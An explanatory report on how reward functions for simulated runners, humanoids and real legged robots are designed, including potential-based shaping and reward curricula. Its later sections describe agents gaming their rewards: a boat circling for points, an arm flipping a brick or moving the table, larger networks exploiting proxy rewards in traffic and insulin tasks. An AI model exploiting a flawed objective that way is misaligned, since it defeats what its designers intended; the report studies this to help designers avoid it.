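# Hand-designed reward functions in reinforcement learning and methods that learn without them

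## What is a reward function, and what does a hand-written one look like?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that calculates it. For a robot, simulated or real, a person usually writes this rule by hand as a weighted sum of several terms, then tries different weights until the trained robot behaves acceptably. The agent learns whatever raises the sum, so the person who writes the rule determines what it learns, including behaviours they did not anticipate. In methods without such a rule, the agent practises against an objective it can compute for itself, such as reaching situations it has not met before, and learns a set of behaviours that people may later use.

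### A simulated runner

A common test case is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, as if between two panes of glass. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Half Cheetah*, lists nine body parts and six driven joints, three in the back leg and three in the front. The body and the physics simulator around it make up the environment. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, the agent reads 17 numbers from the environment: the height and tilt of the body, the six joint angles, and the speeds of the body and joints. These numbers are an observation, a partial description of the situation, because they leave out how far along the track the runner has come. A complete description is a state, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's vocabulary, explains, but writers often loosely call an observation the state too.

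The agent responds with an action, which consists of six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque (turning force) for each joint. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. Today the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters. Many policies are partly random. The network outputs a mean and a spread for each torque, and the agent draws the torque from that distribution, so it tries new movements. The simulator then advances the body by one step, and the cycle repeats. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.

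Tasks of this kind are called continuous control because a joint accepts any torque in its range, whereas an agent playing an Atari game picks one of a few buttons. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) assembled 31 such tasks into a benchmark in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, partly because methods built for button presses do not carry over well. If each torque is limited to a few levels, the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of joints. Three levels per joint give 729 possible actions for HalfCheetah's six joints and about 129 million for a humanoid with 17.

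This matters because robots' motors take continuous commands, many at once and many times a second. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) control the 12 leg joints of TOCABI, a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid robot, with a policy that issues new commands 125 times a second. Each command is either a torque or a target angle, which a simple controller converts into a torque.

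The standard HalfCheetah reward has two terms:

reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared torques)

Forward speed is the distance covered during the step divided by 0.05 seconds, and it is negative when the runner goes backwards. The second term penalizes effort by subtracting a tenth of the sum of the squared torques. Suppose the runner covers 0.25 m in one step, which is 5 m/s, with all six torques at 0.5. The squared torques add up to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the penalty is 0.15 and the reward for the step is 5 − 0.15 = 4.85.

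The weight of 0.1 sets the trade-off between speed and effort. With every torque at its limit the penalty is 0.6, so going from half torque to full torque increases the reward only if it adds more than 0.45 m/s of speed. Physics does not determine this value, and the version of the runner that Duan and colleagues released uses 0.05. For people who bring their own robot models, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends setting the weight to 0 while prototyping and raising it as needed, which amounts to trial and error. The Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* documents a variant that returns speed and effort as two separate numbers and lets the user choose the weights; weights of 1 and 0.1 reproduce the standard reward.

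The formula has no term for posture, and HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so a runner that slid along on its back at 5 m/s with the same torques would also score 4.85.

The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode. A thousand steps with a reward of 4.85 each give a return of 4,850. Maximising the return rather than each step's reward matters because a low-reward step, such as a crouch before a leap, can lead to better ones. Most algorithms also reduce the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value, and with γ = 0.97, about 5%. OpenAI gives an intuitive reason for discounting, that cash now is better than cash later, and a mathematical one, that an infinite sum of rewards may not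 be finite without it.

The designer also has to choose the discount factor. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found that 0.97 helped when a humanoid only had to walk at a commanded speed, and 0.99 helped when it had to reproduce a human dance.

Two learning algorithms appear throughout this literature, and both take the reward function as given. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected slightly more likely, then discards the data and repeats. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and learns from it to estimate the return from each action. It shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates, while adding a bonus for randomness.

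### A body that can fall over

A humanoid's reward function needs more than terms for speed and effort. The most widely available simulated humanoid, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, has 17 driven joints and a reward with four terms. The humanoids in the 2016 benchmark had a similar reward with quite different numbers.

| Term | Humanoid, version 5 (Farama Foundation) | Humanoids of Duan and colleagues |
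|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | + 1.25 × speed | + 1 × speed |
| Staying upright | + 5 per step | + 0.2 per step |
| Effort | − 0.1 × sum of squared torques | − 0.0005 × sum of squared torques |
| Contact with the ground or itself | − 0.0000005 × squared force | − 0.000005 × force |
| Drifting sideways or bouncing | no term | − 0.005 × (squared sideways speed + squared vertical speed) |

In the current version, staying upright for a step earns the same reward as moving forward at 4 m/s. In the 2016 version, the equivalent speed was 0.2 m/s. This change could greatly affect behaviour. An episode ends when the torso's height leaves the range of 1 to 2 metres, so a humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns about 5,000. One that runs at 4 m/s earns 10 per step before penalties, but only 3,000 in total if it falls at step 300. Standing is therefore the better policy until the agent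 can run reliably. Duan and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own tasks. Because the reward penalises effort and falling, an agent early in training can settle on staying at the starting point or diving slowly forward.

The contact weight is tiny because it multiplies squared forces, which can be very large. Forces with a combined magnitude of 1,000 reduce the reward by 0.5, about as much as 0.4 m/s of speed adds. Mistakes in such a term are also easy to miss. In version 4 of the environment, a bug held the contact cost at zero, so everyone who trained on that version was using a three-term reward.

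Rewards for real robots are longer, since a policy that works in the simulator must also work on hardware without shaking it to pieces. For TOCABI, Cha and colleagues add up 21 terms. Four concern the commanded speed and heading. Eleven concern the quality of the motion, among them a torso height of 0.92 m, the placing of each foot and an even load on both legs. The remaining six hold down energy use, jerky commands and hard landings. Many of the terms have a bell shape. The one for forward speed is

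1.2 × exp(−(commanded speed − actual speed)² / 0.15)

which gives 1.2 for a perfect match and about 0.92 when the robot is 0.2 m/s off. Here the designer has picked two numbers, the weight of 1.2 and the tolerance of 0.15, and a smaller tolerance would punish the same error more. Elsewhere in the sum there are thresholds too: the penalty on landings starts when a foot comes down faster than 1.5 m/s, and another starts at an impact of 1,100 newtons.

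*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses a reward function with 14 terms for a four-legged robot, with weights from 10 for the gait to −0.00002 for the force on the feet. A proper gait has twice the weight of moving at the commanded speed, so the weights reflect a judgement about how the robot should walk as well as where it should go. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) combines the same kinds of terms for a humanoid called BRUCE and adds one for holding a normal pose when the robot has nothing to do.

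Some of these terms may be unnecessary. Seo and colleagues report that humanoid rewards have often had more than 20 terms, and argue that this makes them hard to tune and the results brittle. Their own walking reward has fewer than ten. They used it to train policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, and the policies worked on the physical robots. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to walk without many of the usual terms. However, some of the designer's knowledge is still present in other parts of the training setup. They end an episode as soon as any part other than a foot touches the ground, raise the penalties gradually during training, and alter the training data to favour a symmetrical walk.

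*OmniRetarget* (2025) describes reward engineering as often the main difficulty in training humanoids and calls the tuning of reward terms "tedious and fragile". Its own reward function needs only five terms because the robot has a clean reference motion to copy, and the effort goes into producing that motion instead.

### Reward, task metric and success

A task metric is the measure a designer uses to judge the trained agent, and it is rarely the return. Cha and colleagues, for example, train a robot on a reward with 21 terms but compare policies by how far the robot's speed strays from the commanded speed. When they trained with three different ranges of random variation in the simulator, the typical error in forward speed was 0.20, 0.27 and 0.35 m/s. A task metric need not share any terms with the reward function, and the learning algorithm never receives it.

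Even in HalfCheetah, the reward and the designer's metric can rank two policies differently. Suppose the metric is distance. One policy averages 5 m/s at half torque, earns 5 − 0.15 = 4.85 per step and covers 250 m in an episode. Another averages 5.2 m/s at full torque, earns 5.2 − 0.6 = 4.6 per step and covers 260 m. The algorithm will settle on the first because it earns more reward, even though the second runs farther. This mismatch is small and perhaps welcome, since motors wear out. It becomes serious when the reward function is misspecified, meaning that its best policy is not the behaviour the designer intended.

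For many tasks the metric is success or failure, so a reward built directly on it is sparse, meaning that it is zero except at success. One of the benchmark tasks of Duan and colleagues rewards a simulated ant or swimmer in a maze only when it reaches the goal. The HalfCheetah reward is dense, with a signal at nearly every step. Devidze (2024) writes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a sparse reward is the easiest to write, but an agent often cannot learn from it in a practical amount of time, and that a hand-made dense reward can lead the agent to a worse policy. Most of the terms in the humanoid rewards above are attempts at reward shaping, which means adding terms that guide learning towards success.

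### Entropy and mutual information

An agent with no task reward still needs some quantity to maximise, and many methods take theirs from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The bonus for randomness in SAC is the entropy of the policy's choice of action. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and ln 2, about 0.69, for a fair coin flip.

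Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Picture an agent in a building with two rooms. It has two skills, where a skill is a policy given a fixed code z, so that a single network holds several behaviours and z selects among them. A coin toss decides which skill runs, and an observer who sees only the room has to guess which one it was. Write Z for the skill and S for the room. The mutual information is the observer's uncertainty before looking minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

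I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Before seeing the room, the uncertainty about which skill is running is ln 2. If each skill keeps to its own room, the room identifies the skill, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is ln 2 − 0 = ln 2, the maximum for two skills. If both skills split their time equally between the two rooms, the room doesn't help identify the skill, and the mutual information is zero. If each skill spends 90% of its time in its own room, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.33 and the mutual information is about 0.37.

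This calculation doesn't involve a task, and neither room is better than the other. But an agent can estimate the quantity from its own experience and learn to increase it, much as it would with a hand-written reward.

A designer writes a reward function to express what an agent should do, such as run forward, stay upright, and avoid straining the motors. This report covers what happens when the function rewards behavior the designer didn't intend, and how much an agent can learn without a hand-written reward function.

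## Why not simply reward success?

A sparse reward, given only for success, matches the designer's goal exactly and has no weights to tune. But an untrained agent moves at random, and it has to succeed by accident at least once before it can learn anything from such a reward.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely random actions are to succeed. Suppose a robot must make 20 suitable moves in a row to reach its goal, which takes one second of simulated time in HalfCheetah, and that one random set of torques in ten is suitable at each step. The chance of success is then 1 in 10²⁰. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports simulating a four-legged robot at about 900,000 steps per second on an ordinary desktop computer. At that speed, the first success would take about 70 million years. The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions,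 and if half of all random torques were suitable, the same computer would need less than half a minute. But the odds shrink exponentially with the length of the task. If the task took 100 moves instead of 20, the wait would be far longer than the age of the universe even if half of all random torques were suitable.

Until that first success, every attempt has a return of zero, so PPO has no basis for favouring one action over another. Some methods address this by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, but reward shaping is more common in robotics. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that receives a reward for each movement towards the object it should grasp.

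### Paying for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it received reward during the half of each lap that approached the goal and no penalty during the other half.

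In an example from a lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a bicycle moves along four places in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each move between places gives a reward of −1, and the move from the fourth place into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward. In the table below, the bicycle starts at the first place and there is no discounting. The last column shows a repair that gives the four places the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in value to the reward for each move.

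| | No bonus | Bonus of 3 for moving forward | Change in value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Move into the goal | +100 | +100 | +91 |
| One move forward, one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| Back and forth for 1,000 moves | −1,000 | +500 | −1,000 |

With the bonus, riding back and forth for 1,000 moves earns 500, while riding to the goal earns 106. The agent that circles has learned correctly, because the bonus has made circling the better policy. After the repair, a move forward still earns 2 straight away, so the guidance is intact, but a move back returns the bonus. (The goal has a value of 0 here. Klassen gives it 9, which raises the direct ride to 106 and leaves it the best choice.)

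Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this repair. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the reward increases by

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added term is also optimal without it, and vice versa, whatever potential the designer chooses.

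The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. After N steps only two pieces remain:

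γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent runs forever and the potential is bounded, γᴺ shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. The other term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer doesn't know the environment's dynamics and original reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies the same.

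### Choosing the potential

The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it sooner. The ideal potential is the highest return the agent could obtain from each state. With it, the best action earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so in practice designers estimate them. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time and each earns a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues estimated the potential as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

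Even the ideal potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tried it on a 25-by-25 grid. Their agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each square and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When they started all the estimates at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. With a start of 1, the estimate for each action it tries falls below those for the untried actions, so it keeps working through all of them. With a start of −1, trying a poor action can raise its estimate above those for the untried actions, so the agent keeps choosing it. With a start of zero, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to settle.

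One remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. On a grid that gave a reward only at the goal, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps only when this constant matched its starting estimates. In another test, a neural network had to rock a car out of a valley, and it did so reliably with only two of the several constants tried. A designer who uses a potential may therefore have one more number to tune.

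Discounting can also penalize small steps forward. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a potential of 100 to one of 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Staying put would earn −1, so moving is still the better choice, but the agent may rate it below actions it hasn't tried. The penalties cancel over the whole path, as the proof requires, but they can mislead the agent early in training, when it has seen little of the path.

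The proof also assumed that the agent carries on forever, but most training uses episodes that end. When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and its value depends on where the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts one step from both, at a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the first goal and 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the second, so the agent learns to go to the wrong one. Setting the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends fixes this, because the two goals then give 0 and 100, as they did before shaping.

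The same applies when an episode runs out of time, as HalfCheetah's does after 1,000 steps. The final state has a potential of zero on that occasion and its usual potential otherwise. This restores the theorem but can have side effects during learning. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grids, the constant they added made all potentials strongly negative, so the return to zero at the end of an episode acted as a large reward. Some agents kept going back to the square where an earlier episode had timed out. Agents in that setting either found the goal very quickly or never found it.

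### Potentials on a humanoid

Most tests of potentials have used grids and other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tried them on a simulated MIT Humanoid, which had to run at commanded speeds using its ten leg joints. They first tuned a baseline reward of eight terms. Two rewarded matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and the others covered smoothness, effort, mechanical limits and avoiding failures such as tipping over. Then they wrote three guiding terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 m, and straight, symmetrical legs.

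One group of agents received these terms directly, so they were rewarded at every step for holding a good posture. A second group received the same terms as potentials, so they were rewarded only for improving their posture. A third group trained on the baseline reward alone. Each group had ten training runs of about half an hour, and the researchers compared the groups on the baseline reward only.

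All three reached similar performance. The agents with potentials learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, which the researchers call a marginal gain. Results with potentials were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct terms and 2.025 for the baseline. The guiding terms improved the gait, since robots trained on the baseline alone tended to run with their legs turned inwards.

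The difference was larger when the researchers varied the weight of one guiding term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Agents with potentials performed about equally well at every weight. Agents with large direct terms gave up baseline reward to satisfy the guiding term. They gave up the most when the term rewarded an upright torso, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

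The experiment doesn't quite test the theorem. Training was unstable with γ in the added term, so Jeon and colleagues left it out and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learning algorithm went on discounting at 0.99. The effect of this change is easy to work out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01 Φ(s′)

The bracket has the form the theorem requires, and the remainder is an ordinary direct term with a hundredth of the potential's weight. The potentials had a tuned weight of 1, so even at ten times that weight, the remainder acts like a direct term with a weight of 0.1, while the tuned direct terms had weights between 1 and 5. This probably explains much of the tolerance to changed weights, and it suggests that leaving out γ did little harm.

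The result comes from one robot and one task and may not hold for every reward. *MAPL* (2026), which learns rewards for walking robots from preferences, reports that rewarding differences in potential helped its own method on four tasks. The same change often made two competing methods unstable or made them stop improving early.

The humanoid experiment shows where potentials are the wrong tool. Robots trained with the direct height term ran at an average height of 0.596 m, close to the requested 0.6 m, while those trained with the potential ran at 0.639 m. A designer who only wants to help the robot learn to run can accept the difference, but one who needs the robot to stay at 0.6 m, perhaps to pass under something, has to reward the height directly.

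### Terms that compete with the task

Many of the terms in a real robot's reward, such as penalties for effort, jerky commands and hard landings, are meant to change the best policy. Putting them in a form that can't change it would defeat their purpose, so designers add them directly to the reward, where their weights affect which policy is best.

The terms conflict most at the start of training. If a designer who cares about energy raises the weight on effort in HalfCheetah from 0.1 to 1, a runner at 5 m/s and half torque earns 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 per step, still much better than the 0 it would earn by doing nothing. But an untrained agent that draws each torque at random between −1 and 1 loses about 2 per step to the effort penalty and goes nowhere. The easiest way for it to improve is to move less. Once it is standing still, a small twitch uses energy and produces almost no speed, so every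 small change lowers its reward. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, because no similar policy is better, even though running is. The agent gets stuck there even though the reward ranks the policies correctly, whereas the circling bicycle had found the best policy under a faulty reward.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the agent may ignore the reward for following the commanded speed and learn to stand still, because standing still avoids several penalties at once. Making the penalties lighter can also fail, because the agent ignores a penalty that is too light.

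The weights are also hard to choose by inspection. The reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has about twenty terms, with coefficients from 40 for exceeding a joint's range to 0.000005 for joint acceleration. Much of that spread compensates for differences in units, so a coefficient's size is a poor guide to how much its term matters. Hwangbo and colleagues estimated that a person who understood both the task and reinforcement learning needed about two days to design and tune the reward for each of their walking policies. A policy for getting up after a fall took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was as easy as the other tasks, but they had to revise the reward several times before the robot stood up safely, because dangers such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs are difficult to express as penalties.

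One response is to use fewer reward terms. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) argues that designers inherited some of these terms from older methods. To hold a robot steady, classical trajectory optimisation needs a penalty on velocity as well as on position, but policy gradient methods such as PPO do not inherently need the velocity penalty.

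Another is to introduce the penalties gradually. The Solo12 designers use

reward = speed term − k × penalties

and raise k slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learns to follow the command in any way it can, and then learns to do it gently. A schedule like this, which starts with an easier problem and makes it harder, is a curriculum. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises its penalties from zero in the same way for a large set of generated robots, and reports that this makes training less sensitive to the exact coefficients. One set of coefficients worked for every body, though the researchers still adjusted four of them to improve the humanoids' gait. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) goes further and adjusts the weights of the secondary terms during training to suit the agent's current ability.

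### Learning the task first

Those papers treat the curriculum as one ingredient among many. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested it separately. They divide the reward into a base part, which helps the agent learn the task, and an auxiliary part, which describes how the agent should behave while doing it:

reward = (1 − w) × base + w × auxiliary

In the first stage w is zero, so the agent trains on the task alone. The second stage begins when the base reward stops improving. To detect this, the program fits a line to the recent, smoothed base reward and waits until the slope is close to zero. The agent must also get at least 1.5 times the base reward of random actions, because the curve is also flat before learning starts. Then w increases linearly to its target over 200,000 steps.

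The method works with algorithms that store past experience, such as SAC and the related TD3. The program saves the base and auxiliary rewards separately for every step, so when w changes, it can recalculate the reward for old experience and continue to learn from it. PPO keeps no old data, so it can't use this part of the method.

Freitag and colleagues compared the curriculum with training on the full reward from the start, in three sets of simulated tasks. Twelve tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection that includes running, swimming and reaching, and their auxiliary term penalised large actions. Four were robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill3, such as picking up a cube or pulling one closer with a tool, with penalties for effort, jerk and abrupt commands. In the third set, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among obstacles while driving smoothly, at a set speed and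 close to a planned path. They did three training runs in every setting, and the table gives averages over SAC and TD3.

| Tasks | Target w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 0.5 | Base reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Control Suite | 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Robot arm | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Robot arm | 0.25 | Full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |
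| Wheeled robot | 0.25 to 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The curriculum's effect varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In finger-spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning, agents trained on the full reward never learned the task, yet SAC's full reward was still 0.44. With the curriculum it was 0.83. An agent can evidently collect a fair amount of reward while failing completely, which is why the base reward in the table improves more than the full reward. In several other tasks the curriculum made little difference, and in a few it lowered the reward. In finger-turn-easy, for example, SAC's reward fell from 0.71 to 0.65. The curriculum helped most where the agent could learn the task but the penalties discouraged the movements it needed to try.

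The details of the schedule mattered less. Switching after 250,000 steps was too early, but still better than no curriculum. Switching after 500,000 or a million steps worked about as well as the automatic rule, and changing w suddenly worked nearly as well as changing it gradually. An earlier version, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), switched abruptly once the policy scored well enough by the agent's own estimate of future reward. The 2026 paper replaced that rule because the threshold often needed tuning for each task, and in one swimming task the agent never reached it.

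A curriculum widens the range of weights that work, but it doesn't remove the need to choose them. On the robot-arm tasks, a target weight of 0.25 was enough to hurt ordinary SAC and TD3, while the curriculum versions still succeeded almost every time. At 0.75, nearly every agent failed, with or without the curriculum. Freitag and colleagues also cite a three-stage reward curriculum for autonomous trucks that its designers found largely ineffective.

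A schedule can't fix every problem with the wheeled robot's reward. The robot earns a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal, and Freitag and colleagues had to leave this bonus out of the weighting. When it shrank along with the base reward, SAC could earn more by ignoring the goal and collecting the auxiliary terms. Even at full value, the bonus is small. With w at 0.5, driving along the planned path at the set speed without accelerating earns about 0.5 per step, so about 20 such steps earn as much as reaching the goal. The TD3 agents trained without the curriculum took slightly longer over their journeys than those trained with it and earned a higher average reward, but they reached the goal no more often.

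## How do hand-tuned rewards lead to behaviour nobody intended?

Working out what the intended behaviour would have scored helps distinguish a misspecified reward from a local optimum. If it would have scored less than what the agent did, the reward is misspecified, and better training will only make things worse. Sometimes neither is the cause, and the behaviour scores well only because of a bug in the simulator. The best-known cases are a mixture of these, although people often describe them as one kind of mistake.

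### The boat, the brick and the table

Most people think the goal of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes researchers using the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each turn to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still averaged 20% more points than human players.

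A boat that completes the course normally can't score as much as one that circles, so the reward ranked circling above racing. The bicycle's reward similarly favoured circling its starting point. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) class the reward for hitting targets as badly designed reward shaping because it wasn't potential-based.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward for success alone, so they also rewarded intermediate stages. During this work, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it, because the reward for grasping used the wrong reference point on the brick. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't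 Work Yet*, identifies that point as the brick's underside. Flipping the brick raised its underside off the table, which earned the arm a reward meant for lifting.

Flipping the brick is also much easier than gripping and lifting it. A full stack might have produced a higher reward, in which case the arm had also failed to learn the best behaviour under the flawed reward. Even so, flipping would have produced no reward if height had been measured correctly. The published reward requires the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table, which Popov and colleagues note is possible only if the arm is holding it.

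The third case involves no shaping. In FetchPush, a simulated arm has to push a block to a target position on a table. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* gives the reward as −1 at every step until the block reaches the target and 0 once it has, and the Farama Foundation counts the block as having reached the target when it is within 5 cm. In 2018 a user reported that an arm trained on this task had moved the table instead of the block. The block moved with the table and came within 5 cm of the target, which ended the penalties.

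Here the reward and the task metric were the same, so a sparse reward does not prevent this kind of failure. The designers assumed the table would stay in place. They could penalise moving it, but fixing it to the simulated floor is simpler, so the fault lies at least as much in the environment as in the reward.

Adding a reward term to fix one failure can cause another. Irpan gives a second-hand account of a simulated hand that was rewarded for how far it drove in a nail. It was supposed to use a hammer, but it punched the nail in with its own limbs. The researchers then added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

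### When the reward is not to blame

Irpan also shows a HalfCheetah that moves forward on its back. The designer wanted it to run and rewarded forward speed, so the agent still earned some reward. Irpan guesses that the agent first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that a single burst of force turned the fall into a flip that earned slightly more. Once it was landing on its back every time, wriggling forward was easier to discover than getting up and running. He considers this a local optimum rather than reward hacking, and thinks such optima are much more common. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduces a public collection of cases, also leaves out solutions that are merely suboptimal.

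The HalfCheetah reward ignores posture, so running upright may not earn the most reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Under this reward, the gait that designers want is a local optimum.

The Lego arm got stuck in a similar way. In one failed run it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. The published rewards, which may differ from those used at that stage, illustrate the problem. Holding the brick close to the stacking position earns up to 0.5 per step, and a finished stack earns 1. With 100 steps left, stacking is worth 100 and holding at most 50. But an arm that lets go and misses drops to 0.125 per step or less, so its first attempts at stacking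 are likely to lower its return.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which real physics wouldn't allow. Repairing the simulator would remove the bug, but they argue that the underlying problem is wider, because the designer had made an assumption about the world without noticing it. The designers of a real traffic system might likewise wrongly assume that the software it depends on is secure. The moving table is another good example of an unnoticed assumption.

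### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early attempt to find out by experiment what makes reward hacking more likely, which individual cases can't show. For each task, they wrote a true reward function, representing what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the agent trains on. They then varied the agent's abilities and measured both rewards.

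Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments. In the first, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In the second, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules during a COVID epidemic. In the third, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. In the fourth, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They also distinguished three kinds of error. A proxy reward can have the right terms with the wrong weights, use a different quantity to represent the same goal, or measure the right thing in too small an area.

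| Environment | Error in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Area | Yes, abruptly |
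| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too lightly | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Quantity | No |
| Insulin | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Quantity | Yes, without an abrupt drop |

The networks' parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward.

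The traffic case with average speed as the proxy reward shows how the true reward can drop abruptly. Smaller networks let the self-driving car merge from a slip road, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. If ten cars are travelling at 30 m/s and an eleventh merges, slowing everyone to 25 m/s, the average speed is 25 m/s. If the eleventh car stays stopped, the average is 300 / 11, or about 27 m/s, so the proxy reward is higher even though that car's passengers never arrive. There is no intermediate step between letting the car merge and stopping it, so the true reward can fall suddenly once a network finds the second strategy, and results from smaller networks give little warning.

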